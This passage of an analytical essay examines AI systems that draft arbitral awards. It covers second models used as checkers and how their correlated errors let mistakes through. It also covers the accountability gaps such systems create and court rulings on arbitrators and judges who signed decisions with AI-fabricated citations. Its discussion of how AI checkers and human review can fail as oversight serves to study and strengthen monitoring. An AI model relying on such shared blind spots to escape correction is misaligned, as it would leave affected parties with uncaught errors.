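A second developer removes the supplier's conflict of interest, but the evidence suggests that it only slightly reduces shared mistakes. Choosing a less capable model may do more. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and those of much weaker, openly available ones had an average correlation of just 0.07. To see what this could mean for the tribunal, let *q* be the checker's error rate. The chance that both systems are wrong becomes

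*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose the weaker checker gets 15% of claims wrong and has a correlation of 0.07 with the drafting system. It shares 109 of the 400 draft errors and exposes the other 291. A checker that is as accurate as the drafting system, but has a correlation of 0.56 with it, exposes only 169. The weaker checker also disagrees with 1,391 correct drafts, compared with 169 for the stronger one. The tribunal's 5,000 review hours would allow about three hours for each of the weaker checker's 1,682 disagreements, so exposing more errors may justify the extra reviews.

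Letting a weaker but different checker overrule the drafts would do more harm than good, and giving it an equal vote might too. When Hossain and colleagues added weaker models to a panel of leading ones, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested on one dataset. On the other dataset, it was right 91.5% of the time, while the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 93.3% of the time without the weaker models. A weak but different model is therefore better for choosing which cases a person should read than for deciding them.

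#### Different methods

A tidy but irrelevant calculation can't affect a solver that applies coded rules. In the tax experiment described earlier, comparing GPT-5's direct answer with the result of its own program let through fewer wrong answers than comparing two direct answers. The methods still have to differ at the step where the mistake occurs, so the solver shouldn't get its dates from the model that wrote the draft.

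Using a different kind of model as the checker does not guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models that also mark texts against set criteria. On a sample of one specialised model's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with an expected figure of about 50%. Some of these errors may have been defensible, because human markers had disagreed about many of the texts, but the language models also repeated errors on texts where the human markers all agreed.

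#### Blind review

A checker that hasn't seen the draft can't anchor on it, which matters particularly for human reviewers. But blind review doesn't prevent mistakes that the checker and the drafter would each make on their own. In most of the experiments above, the models answered separately and their errors were still correlated. Blind review is therefore most useful when the second decision-maker has a different background from the first, such as a construction lawyer for notice disputes.

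#### Separate appointment

A court or oversight body could choose the checker, pay for it from a budget the operator doesn't control, and require public notice before anyone switches it off. Of the four remedies, only this one brings an error check closer to a power check. It also removes the operator's reason to prefer a checker that rarely objects. However, it doesn't reduce shared mistakes by itself, because the body might buy the most accurate model on the market, which could make many of the same errors as the tribunal's model. The body should choose a checker by how many of the system's known errors it catches, as well as by its overall accuracy.

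### Measuring the overlap

To measure how independent the checkers are, researchers would need to count shared errors on full legal cases with agreed answers. Several experienced lawyers would first decide each case separately, and the researchers would keep only the cases on which the lawyers agreed. The drafting system and each possible checker would then decide those cases without seeing one another's answers. Experienced arbitrators who hadn't helped set the answers should also decide them, to test whether human tribunals share as many mistakes as the models do.

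The Colombian study falls short of this because its questions were multiple-choice, most areas of law had only one expert evaluator, and its 87% figure has no baseline for chance.

Measuring a checker's miss rate on a random sample would take many cases. If the drafting system is wrong 4% of the time, 1,000 cases would contain only about 40 errors. If a checker missed half of those, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Narrowing the margin of error to five percentage points would take nearly 400 errors, or about 10,000 cases. Researchers could use fewer cases by collecting decisions already known to be wrong, for example from successful appeals, and mixing them with correct ones. But appeals mostly reveal errors that a losing party was able to spot, so researchers should add some errors found by random audits.

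If the correlation between the two systems' errors were 0.1, a second system as accurate as the first would expose 346 of the tribunal's 400 errors, which would make a strong case for AI checkers. If it were 0.5, the second system would expose 192, and the tribunal would need a different method or a human checker. The researchers should also report each type of error separately, because a checker could catch every misdated notice, miss every misread notice clause, and still have a fairly low correlation overall.

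## Who is accountable for a decision that was automated and then checked?

Suppose a model drafted the award on the builder's claim and counted the 28 days from 1 March. A second model approved the draft, an arbitrator signed it, and an oversight body had audited the system a few months before. The builder wants to know why the count began on 1 March. On Bovens's definition, a person is accountable for that start date only if they have to explain it to a forum that can question them, and they may face consequences.

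### Who answers under each design

| Design | Who can explain the decision | Who can question them | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge or arbitrator who signs | The signer, through written reasons | A higher court, which has much narrower powers over arbitrators | Reputation and future appointments, but rarely money |
| A second model | The operator can describe the model's tests, but may not know why it approved this award | Whoever supervises the operator | The operator's right to run the system, or the vendor's contract |
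| Anonymous validators | Often nobody, because many give no reasons | Nobody, though a larger group can vote again | Staked tokens, usually for voting with the minority |
| An oversight body | Its members, for the system as a whole | A court or parliament | Their posts and reputations |

The judge who signs the decision fits the definition best, but mostly doesn't face the consequences. A higher court can overturn the judgment, while the judge is usually immune from lawsuits. In England, the Arbitration Act 1996 similarly protects arbitrators unless they act in bad faith. A judge who barely read a draft before signing it would probably get the same protection as one who spent a week on the file.

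Validators can lose tokens without having to explain anything, and sometimes they lose them for voting correctly. An oversight body can explain why it let the system keep running, but it has probably never seen the builder's file. Several such bodies existed during Robodebt, and none of them stopped the unlawful scheme.

The vendor of the drafting model may be best placed to find out why the model misreads notice clauses. But the builder has no contract with the vendor, and the vendor's contract with the tribunal may limit its liability for mistakes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets people claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a builder who wrongly lost a $10,000 claim. The tribunal could require the vendor to report known faults, but the builder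 would depend on the tribunal to enforce that requirement.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a decision, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". In the builder's case, the vendor can say it supplied a general tool, and the operator can say a human reviewed every draft. The arbitrator can say the second model flagged no problems, and the oversight body can say the error rate was within its limits. All four may be telling the truth, and adding a fifth check would give each of them another excuse.

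The opposite failure is to blame one person who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the people inside. In her version, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

The invented tribunal could easily create one. Suppose 20 arbitrators share its 10,000 drafts and spend half an hour on each. On the figures used earlier, they would issue 348 wrong decisions a year. The software made 300 of those mistakes and the arbitrators introduced the other 48, but arbitrators signed all of them. A forum that disciplined the arbitrators for all 348 would mostly punish them for errors they had little time to find, and would give the operator no reason to allow them more time.

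Responsibility should follow control as far as possible. The arbitrator should answer for whether they read the contract, the operator for how much time it gave the arbitrator and which known faults it left in place, and the vendor for faults it knew about and didn't report. But the builder can't investigate all this in a dispute over $10,000. It would be fairer for the operator to answer to the builder for the whole result, then recover what it can from the others.

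### ARIHQ v Santé Québec

The Canadian ruling on overreliance on AI mentioned near the start is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Centre de Santé Osman, a care provider, claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for a period between 2019 and 2022. Their agreement required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days of the event or of the date it became known. The authority refused to pay in 2021, and the notice arrived in August 2024. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held that the deadline was valid and dismissed the claim.

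Osman and its association asked the court to annul the award. They first argued that a contract can't shorten the three-year period the law allows for such claims. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this. Even if the arbitrator had misread the law, a court can't annul an award for that. Quebec's Court of Appeal had also upheld a clause that required a contractor to give notice of a claim within 120 days.

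Their second argument succeeded. The arbitrator's own legal analysis relied on five authorities (one article and four decisions), none of which existed. Three of the case references led to unrelated judgments. The health authority objected that no expert had shown that anyone used AI. Sheehan replied that the civil standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, and that the false references were established facts. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result.

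The judgment suggests a two-part test. The court first asks whether the arbitrator significantly departed from the agreed procedure, then weighs how serious the departure was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award. Delegation counts as a departure because the parties chose this arbitrator from a list of ten and could expect him to decide. Clerks, research assistants and AI tools may help, as long as the decision-maker stays responsible for the drafting. A court might therefore uphold an award with a few wrong references or minor AI use.

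Sheehan applied the part about the award's outcome quite generously. He found that the breach had probably mattered because a party could reasonably believe that a more careful check would have made the arbitrator reconsider. But a careful check might also have found the real decision on the 120-day clause, which supports the award. However, the judgment mentions another arbitration on the same issue that reportedly ended differently, so the result was at least open to argument.

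Jeanniot has given a different account. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, he told a trade publication that he drafted the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he didn't check. If so, he delegated the research and not the decision, but the award still cited five sources he had never read as its legal basis. The fabrications are consistent with either account. He doesn't look like a victim of the moral crumple zone, because he chose to use the tool and could have looked up five references in a few minutes.

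The consequences were uneven. The parties had to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days and start again, while Jeanniot received unwelcome publicity. He said he had relied on the service in good faith, but the judgment doesn't identify the tool or its vendor.

Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the Quebec rule closely resembles provisions in the main international texts on arbitration, so other courts may follow the ruling. Courts applying those texts usually look for a serious defect or an effect on the result. Mayer Brown notes that in England the challenger must show that the tribunal might well have decided differently. An award could therefore stand despite invented citations if the outcome would have been the same without them.

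### FJL v TGO

Three months later, a similar problem appeared in a court judgment. In the South African High Court case *FJL v TGO* (2026), a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, a lawyer appointed temporarily to the bench, ordered that the children stay at the private school. He later refused the father permission to appeal and let the order take effect while the father applied to a higher court. Three judges heard the father's challenge to that last decision.

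Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers submitted a list of errors in the acting judge's second judgment. Some real cases had the wrong references, and some quotations combined passages from different cases. Five paragraphs cited a case that didn't exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA". A law librarian confirmed the list, and the mother's lawyers, who had not supplied the false references, accepted it.

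All three judges ruled for the mother, and two found it unnecessary to discuss AI. Justice Ingrid Opperman wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the Lubbe reference, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because nobody had yet heard his side. She wrote that judicial authority must remain "human, accountable and transparent".

Her test comes from section 34 of South Africa's constitution, which gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided by a court or another independent tribunal. She would have held that the judgment infringed the father's right if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine". She didn't say he would also have to show that this affected the result. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* points out that the remark isn't binding, since the case didn't depend on it.

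Because she couldn't reach that conclusion, Opperman reconsidered the enforcement order under real law and came to the same answer as the acting judge. She also described a stricter approach, which India's Supreme Court had adopted that July. Under that approach, a decision that relies on invented precedents is no decision at all, even if the precedents didn't affect the result. This rule is simple to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check. But it would have reopened the question of the children's schooling even though three judges thought the answer was right.

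The case also shows that even when a human signs a decision, there may be no body that can hold them to account. Opperman explained that South Africa's procedure for removing judges covers only permanent ones. A court can decline to reappoint an acting judge, but this produces no public findings and lets the person keep practising as a lawyer. She decided to send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers and keeps its authority over them while they sit as judges and afterwards.

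### Delegation that leaves no trace

Both cases began with citations that anybody could look up. In the drafting tests described earlier, GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its citations wrong. If false citations occur independently, 71% of awards written at that rate with five citations each would contain no false ones. At the 1.23% rate of the best model in those tests, 94% would contain none. These numbers are rough because false citations probably come in clusters, but most awards fully delegated to a model would have no false citations. A tribunal that runs a citation verifier would catch many of the false citations in the other awards. Catching them improves the awards, but it also removes the kind of evidence the Quebec court acted on.

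The builder's award quotes the notice clause correctly and cites no invented cases. If the arbitrator signed it without reading it, the text wouldn't show it. Webber Wentzel argues that proving such a suspicion against a South African judge is close to impossible. Deliberations are confidential, judges don't disclose what their clerks contributed, and courts presume that judges honour their oath unless strong evidence shows otherwise.

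An older South African dispute shows how a court can examine delegation when the text of a decision looks sound. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls working as a trainee for an arbitrator and writing the first draft of an award under his direction. The losing company learned this from the arbitrator's itemised bill and asked the courts to review the award. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld it because the parties had agreed to the trainee's role. The court held that the question was whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. That is a better test of delegation than looking for invented cases, but it needs evidence of what happened in private, and the company had some only because the bill was so detailed.

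### Reasons and the right to contest

The duty to give reasons has two purposes here, and one is to improve the decision. The Quebec court quoted an earlier ruling that people often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. An arbitrator who edits a fluent draft may never discover the mistake. Someone who had to explain from scratch why the builder's notice was late would have to name the day the period began, and might look at the clause again.

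The other purpose of written reasons is to let the losing party object. If the award states that 32 days had passed since 1 March, the builder can reply that the clause counts time from awareness. The builder can make this objection even if the written reasons did not produce the result.

But understanding the mistake may not help the losing party in arbitration. In Quebec, that party would have a better chance of overturning an award if the arbitrator had cited invented cases, even after reading the contract correctly, than if the arbitrator had misread the contract. Courts have good reasons not to rehear every arbitration, but an AI-led procedure could provide its own remedy, such as letting a second arbitrator decide whether the first had misread a clause.

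A party can also lose the right to challenge an award. Mayer Brown warns that in England this may happen if the party didn't spot an opponent's invented citation but could have with reasonable diligence. The rule would be hard on a builder with no lawyer, though it wouldn't apply if the false citation first appeared in the award itself.

### What consent changes

The Quebec court relied on what the parties had agreed, so its reasoning leaves room for them to agree to something else. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* suggests that parties may hand some or all of the decision to AI, and that this would leave very little to challenge. Milo also thinks they can agree to a larger role for AI, as long as they know what they are agreeing to. But French law, according to Mayer Brown, allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator.

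Parties who choose the AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator consent to an AI draft reviewed by a trained human, which is narrower than consenting to an AI decision. If the human signed without reading anything, the builder could argue, as Osman did, that this was not the agreed procedure. But the builder would have to prove that the human hadn't read anything, and the parties never see the draft.

How freely people consent also matters. Two companies that negotiate an AI clause have more choice than a small builder who finds one in the owner's standard contract, or who can't afford any other procedure. Consent can settle who may decide a commercial claim, but somebody must still be accountable for how the system performs.

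### Human-washing

Experiments suggest that people are easily satisfied by human review, so public pressure may not make operators take it seriously. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants in two experiments to assess sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. According to NJB's seminar announcement of the same title, the researchers also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief.

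People saw the algorithm as less fair than the human judge. Adding a human reviewer removed this gap, even when the reviewer did very little. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals, so an operator who looked at average approval would miss that black liberals remained less convinced.

An earlier study, *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), found slightly different results. It asked 1,598 people in the United States to rate the fairness of procedures for deciding on police searches, school admissions and the placement of refugees, on a scale from 1 to 7. A procedure in which an official always did their own analysis alongside the algorithm's scored 5.20 on average. An official working alone scored 4.89, an official who usually just followed the algorithm scored 4.84, and full automation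 scored 4.64.

These participants did rate careful review higher, largely because they expected it to be more accurate. But the difference between 4.89 and 4.84 could be due to chance, so here too an official who mostly followed the machine seemed about as fair as one who worked without it. The differences were also small, and none of the three settings was a court.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. The invented tribunal would need 50,000 hours a year to review every draft for five hours, and 5,000 to review each one for half an hour. If the public finds both equally fair, the operator has little reason to pay for the longer review. It might not even pay for the half-hour review, since five minutes could win the same approval. Perceived fairness still matters, because people are more likely to obey decisions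 they think are fair, but it isn't evidence that anybody is catching the errors.

### What would settle the dispute

Requiring decision-makers to disclose their use of AI would be a start. Under Council of Europe guidelines from December 2025, parties have a right to know which parts of a judicial decision were produced with help from generative AI, but guidance in England and New Zealand doesn't generally require such disclosure from judges. Webber Wentzel, which describes these rules, found no binding duty of disclosure anywhere, although South Africa's draft policy would reportedly require judges to name the tool and describe any material contribution it made. Disclosure alone won't reveal much once every award carries the same sentence about AI assistance, and somebody who has delegated a whole decision has a reason not to disclose it.

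A log of what reviewers opened and changed would be harder to fake. Each of the tribunal's 20 arbitrators signs 500 drafts a year. An arbitrator who catches 25% of the errors and wrongly changes 0.5% of the correct decisions would change the result in about seven of those drafts. The chance of changing none is about 1 in 3,500, so a year without changes would be strong evidence that the arbitrator wasn't really reviewing. It wouldn't prove that the arbitrator failed to review the builder's case, because even a careful reviewer leaves most drafts alone. The log would also have to record whether the arbitrator opened the contract in that case, and for how long.

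A court or oversight body could inspect the log in private, since arbitrators might object that logs breach the secrecy of deliberations. The Quebec court explained that this secrecy exists so that an award reflects only the arbitrator's opinion, and private inspection would serve the same purpose. Arbitrators could make the log misleading by leaving a file open during lunch, so the inspector should also check how many planted errors the arbitrators catch.

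Courts would then have to rule on a case in which nothing was fabricated. For example, an award might have real citations and a defensible result, but the log shows that the arbitrator signed it after 40 seconds without opening the contract. Under the Quebec test, the winner would argue that the arbitrator's breach made no difference to the outcome. On Opperman's reasoning, a litigant whose judge had done the same could argue that the outcome is irrelevant because no court heard the case. Judges would also have to decide whether someone who reads the whole file, agrees with the draft and changes nothing has delegated anything.
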